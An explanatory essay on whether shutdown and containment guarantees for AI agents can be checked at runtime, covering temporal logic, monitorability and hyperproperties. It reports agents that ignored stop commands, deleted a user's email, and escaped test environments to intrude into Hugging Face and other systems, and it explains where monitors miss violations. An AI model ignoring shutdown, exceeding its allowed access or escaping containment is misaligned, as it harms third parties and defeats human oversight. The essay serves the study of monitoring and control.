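# Whether shutdown and containment guarantees for AI systems can be checked at runtime

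## Stop commands, boundaries and the monitor that watches them

Runtime verification is a branch of computer science that deals with checking a system while it runs. A small program called the monitor reads a record of what the system does and compares it with a written requirement. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work at NASA's Ames Research Center dealt with software for spacecraft and aircraft. Researchers now apply the technique to AI agents, systems in which a large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through software tools such as email, databases and web browsers.

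People who deploy agents want guarantees, including that an agent stops when told to and never acts outside the boundary set for it. Mistakes here can be permanent, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists a misconfigured deployment and an unauthorized payment among the irreversible effects. A milder case became widely known in February 2026. Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue had sent repeated stop commands, and she reported that the agent had lost her original instruction during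 "context compaction", when it condensed its working record to save space.

### An agent on a company network

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of chasing unpaid invoices. The agent runs on the company's network, where it can read the accounts database, change records and email the staff. Its boundary is the edge of that network, so any contact with a machine beyond it counts as a crossing. Four events matter:

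- **stop**: an operator gives a stop command;
- **halted**: the agent is halted;
- **act**: the agent has an effect outside itself, such as a sent email or a changed record;
- **cross**: the agent crosses its boundary.

One morning's work might begin like this.

| Position | What happens | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the list of unpaid invoices | none |
| 2 | It looks up a customer's payment history | none |
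| 3 | It marks an invoice as overdue | act |
| 4 | It drafts a reminder | none |
| 5 | It emails the reminder to the account manager | act |
| 6 | An operator tells it to stop | stop |
| 7 | It emails a second reminder | act |
| 8 | It writes a note to itself | none |
| 9 | It shuts down | halted |
| 10 | It is still shut down | halted |

A sequence like this is called a trace. It includes steps at which none of the four events occurs, because some requirements count positions. Formally, a trace is infinite, since a running system has no fixed end. If the agent shuts down for good, the trace repeats "halted" forever. At any given moment, an observer has seen only a prefix, the finite beginning of the trace. At position 6, the prefix ends with the stop command, and the second reminder has not yet occurred.

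Someone has to decide what a real trace records. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of an agent as the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step number. Such a trace has no separate entry for anything the agent does without calling a tool, or for an operator's stop command unless the designers add one.

### Containment, halting and shutdown

The discussion below uses three kinds of requirement. Containment requires that the agent never cross its boundary, halting requires that the run eventually end, and shutdown requires that a halt follow every stop command. Computer scientists call containment a safety requirement because it forbids something bad, and they call halting and shutdown liveness requirements because each requires something good to happen.

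Meeting the halting requirement does not imply meeting the shutdown requirement, or vice versa. An agent that never receives a stop command may run forever and still meet the shutdown requirement, because it had no command to obey. An agent that halts once, starts again the next day and then ignores a stop command forever violates the shutdown requirement, but it still meets the halting requirement, which requires only one halt.

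To state such guarantees exactly, researchers mostly use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. LTL adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "not" (written ¬) and "if … then" (written →).

| Operator | Reading | Example | What the example requires of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | always, from here on | G ¬cross | It never crosses its boundary. |
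| F | eventually: here or at some later position | F halted | It halts sooner or later. |
| X | at the next position | G(stop → X halted) | It is halted one position after every stop command. |
| U | until | ¬cross U halted | It halts at some point and does not cross before then. |
| W | until, or forever | ¬cross W halted | It does not cross before it halts, though it may never halt. |

The first two examples are the containment and halting requirements. The shutdown requirement, G(stop → F halted), combines both operators. Whenever a stop command occurs, the agent must be halted at that position or a later one. In the invoice trace, the stop command occurs at position 6 and the halt at position 9. The stricter G(stop → X halted), which requires a halt at the next position, fails on the same trace because position 7 contains an email and no halt.

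That email breaks none of the three main requirements, because it went to a colleague inside the network and the shutdown formula doesn't restrict what the agent does between the command and the halt. An operator who wants all outside effects to end at once has to add a separate requirement, such as G(stop → X G ¬act). This formula forbids every act after a stop command, so the second reminder violates it.

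If a company runs several agents, the monitor must also match each stop command to a halt by the same agent. Otherwise, one agent's halt could satisfy the rule while another agent kept running. Leucker and Schallhart (2008) discuss the same problem in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, using the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Written as G(open → F close), the rule would let a program open two files and close only one, so they attach a file's identifier to both events and require the formula to hold for each identifier.

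### What goes into a monitor and what comes out

Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It may do so online, taking in each event as it occurs, or offline, from a stored log. The natural verdicts are true and false, but two are too few. Take G ¬cross on the invoice trace. After position 5 the agent has not crossed its boundary, so "false" would be wrong; "true" would be wrong as well, because a crossing could come at position 6. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use a third verdict, inconclusive. The definitions refer to the ways in which the prefix could go on:

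- the verdict is **true** if every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the requirement;
- it is **false** if no continuation does;
- it is **inconclusive** if some continuations satisfy the requirement and others violate it.

Under these definitions, a monitor must meet two requirements, which Leucker and Schallhart call impartiality and anticipation. An impartial monitor gives no definite verdict while any continuation could still overturn it. An anticipatory monitor gives a definite verdict as soon as every continuation would lead to the same one.

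The containment monitor has two internal states, "no crossing yet" and "crossed". It starts in the first and outputs "inconclusive" at every event until a crossing occurs. Then it moves to the second and outputs "false" from then on, whatever happens next. It needs to remember only its current state, not the trace. A monitor for F halted moves from "inconclusive" to "true" instead. On the invoice trace, it outputs "inconclusive" eight times and "true" from position 9 onwards. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that definite verdicts are permanent. This follows from the definitions, since any continuation of a longer prefix was already a continuation of the shorter one.

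A monitor that stores even one state between events differs from most of the protection that agents now have. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with agents are mostly rules applied to a single tool call or prompt. Such a rule can catch a boundary crossing if the call itself shows the destination. It cannot detect that an otherwise harmless email was sent after a stop command, because that violation depends on the order of events.

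The monitor needs only the events and the requirement, not a model of how the agent picks its next step. Leucker and Schallhart point out that the method therefore works on "black box" systems, whose insides the observer does not know. A company that rents its agent from an AI developer is in nearly the same position, because it can log the agent's tool calls but has no usable account of the computation behind them.

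However, treating the system as a black box can leave the monitor inconclusive for longer. Bollig represents a complete black box as a system that might produce any infinite sequence of events, so the monitor must consider every conceivable continuation when it applies the three definitions. Extra knowledge about the system shrinks that set. If the operator can rely on the assumption that a halt is permanent and that a halted agent cannot cross, the containment monitor can output "true" at position 9 of the invoice trace, where it would otherwise have to remain inconclusive.

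### Proof, testing and watching

The older methods check software before it is deployed. In theorem proving, an engineer proves that a program is correct, much as a mathematician proves a theorem. In model checking, a tool examines every run of a model of the system, usually one with finitely many states. Unlike a monitor, a successful proof covers all runs, including those nobody would have thought to try.

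But the proof holds for a model of the system. The real system may behave differently, and a faithful model may have far too many states to explore. The difficulty is acute when the system contains LLMs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking facts, describes proof about a whole pipeline containing an LLM as currently impractical and recommends runtime verification as a complement to proof. Checking one observed run is also a smaller task than checking all possible runs, and it often takes much less computation.

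Testing works on the real system but covers only the runs that the testers choose. Yue's case shows how those runs can miss a failure. By Ahmed's account, she first tried the agent on a small "toy" set of emails and then ran it on her whole inbox, which was too large for the safeguards she had used in the trial. The compaction that erased her instruction happened only in the longer run. Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor built into the finished product can be seen as "testing forever". A monitor attached to Yue's live inbox would at least have covered the run in which the deletions happened.

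*Introduction to Runtime Verification* describes the method as giving precise information about a single execution but limited coverage, so a deployed agent that passes in one run may still fail in the next. The evidence on agents so far is encouraging but narrow. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety on LLM agents. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65.37%. The reviewers add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons, whereas a shutdown requirement has to hold indefinitely.

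Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Because of this limit, known as the halting problem, analyzing an agent's code in advance cannot always replace monitoring it, although many particular programs can be proved to halt.

### The unanswered command

A monitor waits for events instead of predicting them, which is a problem when it has to check a stop command. At position 8 of the invoice trace, two positions after the operator's command, the agent has sent another email and written itself a note, and it is still running. It could halt at position 9, which would answer the command, or never halt, which would violate the shutdown requirement, so the verdict on G(stop → F halted) is inconclusive. The verdict would be the same if the agent had sent a million more emails in the meantime. Leucker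 and Schallhart point out that, in general, the acknowledgement of a pending request might always come with the next observation, so no finite trace proves that it will not come.

The system of Elkoussy and Perez checks each proposed tool call against the run so far and can block a call that would definitely violate a rule. If a rule requires something to happen eventually, a violation can't be established until the run ends, so the system postpones the check until then. This does little harm in the benchmark, where each run is limited to between 20 and 60 tool calls, depending on difficulty. But an agent that processes a company's invoices year after year has no end point at which to check such rules.

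*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired during a training run at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert counts as the stop command and the manual ending as the halt, the run satisfied the requirement "every stop command is eventually followed by a halt". A monitor checking only that requirement would have had no grounds to report a failure during the delay, although most operators would have called it one long before the end. The monitor would have had grounds if the requirement had included a deadline, but "eventually" sets none. How long must a monitor wait after an unanswered stop command before it can report that the guarantee has failed,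 and does such a moment exist?

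## When a finite observation can settle a requirement

A monitor can never establish a violation of the plain requirement that a halt eventually follow every stop command, because the halt might still come. It can never confirm the requirement either, because the operator might give another stop command that the agent ignores forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, make the same argument about requests and acknowledgements in general, and conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for a requirement of this form.

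For other requirements, a single event is enough. For example, one crossing violates G ¬cross. An engineer can tell which kind a requirement is from the requirement itself, before the agent runs.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

Write Σ for the set of possible events and Σ^ω for the set of infinite traces made from them. If u is a prefix and σ an infinite continuation, then uσ is the whole trace. In this notation, the three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues on a requirement φ take the following form (⊨ means "satisfies"):

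[u ⊨ φ] =

- **true**, if uσ ⊨ φ for every σ in Σ^ω;
- **false**, if uσ ⊭ φ for every σ in Σ^ω;
- **?** (inconclusive), otherwise.

The resulting logic, LTL3, has the same formulas as LTL but assigns verdicts to finite prefixes. A prefix is **good** for φ if its verdict is "true", **bad** if its verdict is "false", and **inconclusive** otherwise.

The verdicts on the parts of a requirement do not always determine the verdict on the whole. Let p and r stand for unrelated observable facts, and let ∨ mean "or". Before anything has happened, F p and F ¬p are both inconclusive, but F p ∨ F ¬p is already true because the first event will either show p or not. F p ∨ F r also has two inconclusive parts, but it is itself inconclusive. A company that runs one monitor per requirement and then combines their outputs can therefore miss a verdict that a single monitor for the combined requirement would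 give. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 could not be defined by building up from the parts of a formula. Amjad and colleagues got around this by assigning each part the set of traces and prefixes that settle it, instead of a single verdict, and by treating "?" as the absence of a truth value.

One more event can settle some inconclusive prefixes. For p U r, three positions with p and no r are inconclusive, but an r at the fourth would make the prefix good, and a fourth position with neither p nor r would make it bad. Other prefixes have no finite extension that is good or bad, and Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call these **ugly**. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives the example a ∧ X(GF b), where ∧ means "and". The formula requires a at the first position and b infinitely often from the second position on. If a is missing from the first event, the monitor reports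 a violation at once. If a is present, the verdict depends on whether b recurs infinitely often, which no finite observation can show. The monitor then enters a state that outputs "?" and has no path to any other verdict, which Bauer calls a "?-trap".

### Safety, co-safety and liveness

Three classes of requirement follow from these definitions. (Researchers usually say "property" for a requirement considered as the set of traces that satisfy it.)

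- In a **safety property**, every violating trace has a bad prefix.
- In a **co-safety property**, every satisfying trace has a good prefix.
- In a **liveness property**, no prefix is bad: every prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property.

G p is a safety property, since any trace that violates it contains a first position without p. F p is a co-safety property. Negating a safety property always yields a co-safety property, because a bad prefix for φ is a good prefix for ¬φ. A requirement can also belong to both classes. For example, X p concerns only the second position, so the first two events determine whether it holds.

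Liveness, unlike co-safety, is not the dual of safety, and a property such as F p can be both co-safety and liveness. The requirement ¬cross U halted (the agent halts at some point and does not cross before then) is not a safety property, because a run that neither crosses nor halts violates it without producing a bad prefix. It is not a liveness property either, because crossing before halting does produce one.

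Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is nevertheless the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property P, let S be the set of traces that have no prefix bad for P. S is a safety property and contains all of P. Let L consist of P together with every trace outside S. Any trace in both S and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of the two. L is a liveness property because every prefix u has a continuation in L. If u is not bad for P, some continuation of u is in P and hence in L. If u is bad, every continuation is outside S and hence in L.

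For ¬cross U halted, the safety part is ¬cross W halted, which forbids a crossing before the halt, and F halted can serve as the liveness part. The split is useful because P and S have the same bad prefixes, so every violation of P that a monitor can report is also a violation of S. If the agent stays inside its boundary but never halts, it violates only the liveness part, and a monitor cannot report that violation.

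### Monitorable requirements

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the notion of monitorability in 2006. Their question concerned one prefix at a time: given what the monitor has seen, can some finite continuation still lead to a verdict? Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart turned this into a test of the requirement itself by asking it of all prefixes. In Bauer's notation, a requirement is **monitorable** if

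∀u ∃v: uv is good or uv is bad,

where u and v are finite. In other words, it has no ugly prefixes. At every moment of every run, watching further could still produce an answer.

All safety properties pass this test. If every continuation of a prefix u satisfies the property, u is already good. Otherwise some continuation violates it, and by the definition of safety the violating trace has a bad prefix. A bad prefix stays bad when more events follow, so the violating trace has a bad prefix long enough to extend u. The same argument works for co-safety properties, with "good" and "bad" exchanged.

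A finite observation can settle some liveness properties but not others. It can't settle the standard examples, which has encouraged the mistaken idea that a monitor can do nothing with liveness. Bauer writes that "a request will eventually be answered" has no finite witness of violation or satisfaction, arguing that every finite sequence has an extension that satisfies it. The conclusion is right if requests can keep coming, but the reason rules out only witnesses of violation. Every finite sequence also has an extension that satisfies F p ("eventually p"), yet the first p confirms F p permanently.

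Since a liveness property has no bad prefixes, it is monitorable exactly when every prefix can be extended to a good one. F p is monitorable because p may always come next. GF p, which requires p at infinitely many positions, is not, because no finite number of occurrences is enough. An observer can confirm F p but never refute it, and can do neither for GF p. An unmonitorable requirement need not be a liveness property. Bauer's a ∧ X(GF b) is unmonitorable because it has a ?-trap, but a first event where a does not hold refutes it.

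Bollig classifies eight formulas by safety, co-safety and monitorability. The liveness column below follows from the definition.

| Formula | What it requires | Safety | Co-safety | Liveness | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | p at every position | yes | no | no | yes |
| F p | p at some position | no | yes | yes | yes |
| X p | p at the second position | yes | yes | no | yes |
| GF p | p at infinitely many positions | no | no | yes | no |
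| FG p | p at every position from some point on | no | no | yes | no |
| X p ∨ GF p | p at the second position, or at infinitely many | no | no | yes | no |
| p U r | r at some position, and p at every position before it | no | yes | no | yes |
| F p ∨ G r | p at some position, or r at every position | no | no | yes | yes |

Five of the eight are liveness properties, and two of those five are monitorable.

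F p ∨ G r is the only monitorable formula in the table that is neither safety nor co-safety. If p is "halted" and r is "no act", the formula becomes F halted ∨ G ¬act, which means "if the agent ever acts, it must halt at some point". On the invoice trace of the previous section, the agent first acts at position 3, when it marks an invoice as overdue. From then on only a halt can satisfy the requirement, and the halt at position 9 produces the verdict "true". The formula is monitorable because a halt at any earlier position would also have produced that verdict. If the agent had sent its emails and then run forever without halting, it would have violated the requirement, but the monitor would have remained inconclusive for the whole run. The monitor also remains inconclusive if the agent never acts and never halts. That run satisfies the requirement, but no prefix is enough to prove it, because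 the agent could always act next and then never halt.

The second event determines whether a monitor can reach a verdict on X p ∨ GF p. If p holds there, the monitor outputs "true". If not, only GF p can still satisfy the formula, and no finite observation can settle GF p, so the prefix is ugly. A monitor for this formula is therefore useful only for the first two events. The formula looks more monitorable than it is under the older notion, which assesses each prefix separately. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) notes that it is monitorable relative to every prefix of length one, because p at the next position would always settle it.

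The problem also occurs outside such constructed examples. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) reports a test on 97 LTL formulas from a well-known collection of specification patterns, which Matthew Dwyer and colleagues compiled from requirements that engineers often write. Of these, 55 were monitorable and 42 were not.

### Verdicts that may come and verdicts that must

The halting requirement, F halted ∨ G ¬act, is monitorable under this definition, yet an agent can violate it without the monitor ever reporting a violation. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, observe that monitorability in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks makes a verdict possible but does not guarantee one. They use a stricter definition, which they credit to Schneider. A requirement is **violation-monitorable** if some monitor detects every violation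 after finitely many events and never gives a wrong verdict. It is **satisfaction-monitorable** if some monitor does the same for every satisfaction. For infinite traces, these are exactly the safety and co-safety properties, so F p ∨ G r is neither.

Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, treat the disagreement as a trade-off in which more requirements qualify as the user demands less of the monitor. Their example is "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". The equivalent for an agent would be G ¬cross ∧ F halted. This is monitorable in the sense of Pnueli and Zaks, because a crossing at any time would refute it. But unless the operator can assume that halts are permanent, a monitor can never confirm it, because a crossing might follow a halt. The monitor also can't detect the violation when an agent stays inside its boundary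 but never halts.

The table below sets out what a user gets under each definition and which of Bollig's eight formulas qualify.

| Definition | What the user can rely on | Formulas that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Sound monitor only | A definite verdict is never wrong, but none may be possible | All eight |
| Weakly monitorable | At least one prefix yields a verdict | All except GF p and FG p |
| Monitorable | A verdict remains possible at every moment | G p, F p, X p, p U r, F p ∨ G r |
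| Violation-monitorable | The monitor reports every violation | G p, X p |
| Satisfaction-monitorable | The monitor confirms every satisfaction | F p, X p, p U r |
| Completely monitorable | Every run ends in a correct verdict after finitely many events | X p |

The bottom row holds only if traces are infinite. Aceto and colleagues also allow runs that end, and X p then has no complete monitor because a run may stop after the first event. In their setting, the only completely monitorable requirements are the trivial ones, satisfied by every run or by none.

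For a guarantee such as containment, violation-monitorability is the natural property to require, since an operator mainly wants to hear about every breach. The weaker label can be almost useless. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) illustrates this with a requirement written in a text encoding that includes 33 non-printable characters. A monitor can wait for a particular one of those characters to appear, since that would prove an encoding error. This monitor is small and meets the definition, but it checks almost nothing about the requirement.

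The same thing can happen by accident when someone joins two requirements. Let p be "the agent reports its status". GF p, which requires reports to keep coming forever, is not monitorable. GF p ∧ G ¬cross is monitorable, because a crossing after any prefix would refute it. But its monitor reacts only to crossings, so it gives the same verdicts as a monitor for G ¬cross alone. A vendor could truthfully describe the combined requirement as monitorable even though no monitor can check the reporting half. Applying the stricter test to each part separately would reveal this, since GF p fails it.

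### A hierarchy with machine-checked proofs

Researchers have used these definitions loosely enough to make errors. Bauer reports that Yliès Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the monitorable properties are exactly the *obligation properties*, which combine safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or", but later corrected this. Aceto and colleagues found that two definitions in the same line of work were supposed to coincide with safety and co-safety but do not. These errors are a good reason to value the hierarchy that Amjad and colleagues published in 2026, all of which they verified with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

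Their result orders the classes by inclusion:

completely monitorable ⊂ safety or co-safety ⊂ obligation ⊂ monitorable ⊂ weakly monitorable

Every inclusion is strict. The smallest class, the completely monitorable properties, contains exactly the properties that are both safety and co-safety, such as X p. It excludes G p, which is only a safety property. The formula F p ∨ G r is an obligation property but is neither safety nor co-safety. Some monitorable properties are not obligation properties. We can construct one from any non-obligation property φ by adding a new event c and changing the requirement to "φ, or c occurs at some point". If φ is GF p, the result is GF p ∨ F c, which is monitorable because c can always come next and satisfy the requirement, as with the non-printable character. Finally, X p ∨ GF p is weakly monitorable because it has good prefixes, but it is not monitorable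 because it also has ugly ones.

"Monitorable" can mean either that some prefix leads to a verdict (the weak sense) or that every prefix can lead to one. Amjad and colleagues call the every-prefix sense "BLS monitorability", after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, and say that many papers credit the weak sense to Pnueli and Zaks. Aceto and colleagues think the original definition allows both readings. Anyone comparing two tools should therefore check which sense each one uses.

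The choice also affects what happens when a company combines requirements. If two requirements are monitorable, so are their negations, conjunction and disjunction. But the conjunction of two weakly monitorable requirements may not be weakly monitorable. X p ∨ GF r and X ¬p ∨ GF r are each weakly monitorable, since a second event with p confirms the first and one without p confirms the second. No second event can do both, so their conjunction is equivalent to GF r, which no finite prefix can settle. Even in the stronger sense, infinitely many monitorable requirements may not be monitorable together. For example, "at least n reports" is monitorable for every n, but meeting all of these requirements takes infinitely many reports.

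Klaus Havelund and Doron Peled classify properties by whether a finite prefix can always, sometimes or never reveal a violation, and separately by whether it can always, sometimes or never reveal a satisfaction. A finite prefix always reveals a violation of a safety property and a satisfaction of a co-safety property, but never a violation of a liveness property. For someone choosing what to monitor, these two answers are more informative than a single yes or no. For p U r, a finite prefix always reveals a satisfaction but only sometimes a violation. It reveals a violation if it reaches a position with neither p nor r before any r has occurred. An endless run of p without r also violates p U r, but no finite prefix reveals this.

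Monitorability does not fit neatly into this scheme. Amjad and colleagues report that Havelund and Peled found both monitorable and unmonitorable properties in several of their classes. Bollig's table contains such a pair, F p ∨ G r and X p ∨ GF p. For both, a finite observation can never establish a violation but can sometimes establish satisfaction. The first is monitorable because a good prefix always remains possible. The second is unmonitorable because, if p is false at the second event, no further finite observation can settle the property.

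### The cost of finding out

An engineer can in principle test any LTL requirement for monitorability by building its monitor and looking for a ?-trap. The difficult step is building the monitor. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) note in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking* that its size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula, so a formula with n symbols may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states.

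Some tests skip the full construction and take less computation. Diekert and colleagues test requirements written as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through marked states infinitely often. Their procedure goes through the sets of states the machine could be in after some prefix and, for each set, looks for a finite continuation after which the machine accepts either everything or nothing. Because the procedure keeps only a little of this in memory at once, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in that class, and all known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

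For LTL formulas, the exact complexity is unknown. Translating a formula into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger, so the same procedure gives only an EXPSPACE upper bound (exponentially growing memory), while the best known lower bound is PSPACE-hardness. Bauer announced in 2010 that the problem was PSPACE-complete for LTL too, but Diekert and colleagues treated it as open five years later, and Bollig's notes of 2026 still list both bounds. Some papers had likewise placed the test for liveness in PSPACE, but Diekert and colleagues proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete for LTL. That is surprisingly high for a class with such a simple definition, since testing for safety is only PSPACE-complete.

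These worst cases depend on the length of the formula, not the length of the run, and an engineer does this computation only once, before deployment. People usually write short formulas. Monic, the tool that *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* introduces, classified all 97 patterns in 0.07 seconds with 20 megabytes of memory. It also corrected an earlier published classification that had listed one monitorable formula as unmonitorable.

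For certain safety and co-safety formulas, a monitor doesn't need an automaton. Brunello and colleagues prove that a program can evaluate these formulas directly on the events so far, in time proportional to the length of the prefix times the length of the formula. Every good or bad prefix must contain all the evidence needed to evaluate the formula. F p meets this condition, but F(p ∧ (X q ∨ X ¬q)) does not, although the two are equivalent because q will either hold or not hold at the next position. On a prefix that ends with the first p, direct evaluation of the longer formula misses a verdict that is already certain, because there is no next event to check. Two equivalent ways of writing a requirement can therefore produce verdicts at different times.

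### When the end of the log counts as the end of the run

LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces, removes the inconclusive verdict by treating the last entry of a log as the end of the run. Every formula is then either true or false of a completed log. For example, F p is false on any log without p, and G p is true on any log where p holds throughout. Amara and colleagues say that work based on finite traces avoids the question of monitorability, because every property becomes monitorable.

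But LTLf evaluates only the finite log, while an operator asking about a running agent wants to know about its continuing run. On a finite log, GF p requires p to hold at or after every position, including the last, so it is true exactly when p holds at the last entry. The same is true of FG p. On infinite traces, the two formulas differ. If p means that the agent reports its status, an agent that reports at every other position forever satisfies GF p but violates FG p. Under LTLf, both formulas are true if that agent's log is cut right after a report, and both are false if it is cut one entry later.

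Using LTLf to monitor a run that is still going also brings back the inconclusive verdict. Brunello and colleagues define a monitor for this case that considers all finite continuations of the prefix instead of all infinite ones. For GF p it outputs "?" after every event, because the next event can always change whether p holds at the last entry.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, offer a compromise with four verdicts. Their version keeps LTL3's "true" and "false" but replaces "?" with "presumably true" or "presumably false", depending on how the formula would evaluate if the run had just ended. On the invoice trace, the shutdown requirement would be presumably true up to position 5, presumably false from the stop command at position 6 through position 8, and presumably true again from the halt at position 9. An operator may well find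 this more helpful than ten inconclusive verdicts in a row, since it shows that a command is outstanding. However, later events can overturn a presumptive verdict any number of times, and Amjad and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees its correctness. A verdict of "presumably false" describes the present state of the run and doesn't establish that the agent has broken its guarantee.

Whether LTLf is the right logic depends on why the log ends. In Elkoussy and Perez's benchmark, runs are limited, so the log ends when the run ends, and a rule that is unmet at that point has failed. If an operator exports the invoice agent's log at midnight while the agent keeps working, the log ends only because it was exported. Under LTLf, a stop command at 11:58 p.m. with no halt logged after it would count as a violation, even if the agent halted at 12:01 a.m.

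## Containment requirements

The plain containment requirement, G ¬cross, is a safety property, so a monitor can detect every breach but can never confirm that containment will last. Many companies would want a less absolute rule.

The invoice agent might occasionally need to contact a customer's server, with an operator's permission. Let "approved" be the event that the operator gives permission. The formula ¬cross W approved forbids any crossing before the first approval. It is also a safety property, because every run that violates it contains a first unapproved crossing. But if the agent waits for the first approval, the formula is then true for good, and the verdict stays "true" even if the agent crosses a thousand times afterwards.

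A stricter rule requires a fresh approval for each crossing:

(¬cross W approved) ∧ G(cross → X(¬cross W approved))

After each crossing, the agent must not cross again until another approval arrives. This rule has no good prefixes, since an unapproved crossing could always come later.

A containment requirement might instead allow some early crossings, provided that the agent is permanently isolated from some point on. This is FG ¬cross, an instance of the unmonitorable formula FG p. No finite part of a run can settle whether the requirement holds, because crossings could stop forever after the millionth, or begin after a year without any and keep recurring forever.

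The difficulty is that "some point" leaves the start of isolation unspecified. If the operator ties the rule to a recorded event, such as "disconnected", it becomes G(disconnected → G ¬cross), and any crossing after a disconnection violates it. This version doesn't require a disconnection to happen, so the operator has to check separately that one does.

| Requirement | Formula | Can a monitor detect every breach? | Can it confirm compliance? |
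|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | G ¬cross | yes | never |
| No crossing before the first approval | ¬cross W approved | yes | once an approval arrives |
| A fresh approval for each crossing | (¬cross W approved) ∧ G(cross → X(¬cross W approved)) | yes | never |
| No crossing after disconnection | G(disconnected → G ¬cross) | yes | never |
| Permanent isolation from some point on | FG ¬cross | no, not even one | never |

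### When the verdict comes too late

A monitor can report that an agent has crossed a containment boundary only after the crossing has happened. A prompt report may be enough if the effect can be reversed, but not if the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, because the disclosure cannot be undone.

In practice, the report can also come long after the event. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. According to OpenAI's later technical report, its agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity, which staff connected to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. By then Hugging Face had published its own account. OpenAI (2026)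 announced its role on 21 July and acknowledged that Hugging Face had independently detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents gain internet access they were not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research environment, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

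Anthropic's crossings went unnoticed for longer. The earliest dated from April, and the company found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 past test runs. The review began on 23 July and had identified three incidents, involving six runs, by the next day. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both disclosed further escapes on the same day in August.

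None of these delays came from the logic of the requirement. Anthropic's stored transcripts contained enough evidence to find the breaches, and the company concluded that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI had alerts, but the alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the run. A monitor can also be wrong because it was given a false assumption. Anthropic and its testing partner both believed that the test environment had no internet access, and a monitor that relied on this belief could have wrongly output "true" for G ¬cross before the first event.

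Faster detection would have limited the damage but could not have undone all of it. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and access keys, but it could not recall the private code that the agents had downloaded. Preventing irreversible effects like this requires a gate that checks an action before it takes effect and can refuse it, but a gate can enforce only some requirements.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

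An agent can also leak information without crossing its boundary. Suppose the company's legal department keeps a confidential list of customers it plans to sue. The invoice agent can read the list, but the account managers must not learn who is on it. Consider two runs in which the agent handles the same invoice and only the list differs.

| Position | Run A: the customer is on the list | Run B: the customer is not on the list |
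|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent checks the list | The agent checks the list |
| 2 | It emails a reminder to the account manager | It drafts a reminder |
| 3 | It writes a note to itself | It emails the reminder to the account manager |

The emails have identical wording and never mention the list, and neither run contains a crossing. But an account manager who knows the agent's habits can tell from the timing whether the company plans to sue.

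This agent violates **non-interference**, the requirement that secret information make no difference to what the observer sees. No requirement on single traces can express non-interference. Suppose some requirement P did. An agent that always behaves as in run A, whatever the list contains, leaks nothing, so run A must satisfy P. By the same argument, run B must satisfy P. An agent that produces both runs would then satisfy P as well, although it leaks the secret.

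Non-interference is therefore a **hyperproperty**, a requirement on the whole set of traces that a system can produce. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. To write hyperproperties down, researchers use HyperLTL, which adds the quantifiers "for every run" (∀) and "there is a run" (∃) to LTL. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) describes ordinary LTL as the part of HyperLTL with a single quantifier. With π and π′ standing for runs that differ only in their secrets, a strict form of non-interference is:

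∀π ∀π′ G(email_π ↔ email_π′)

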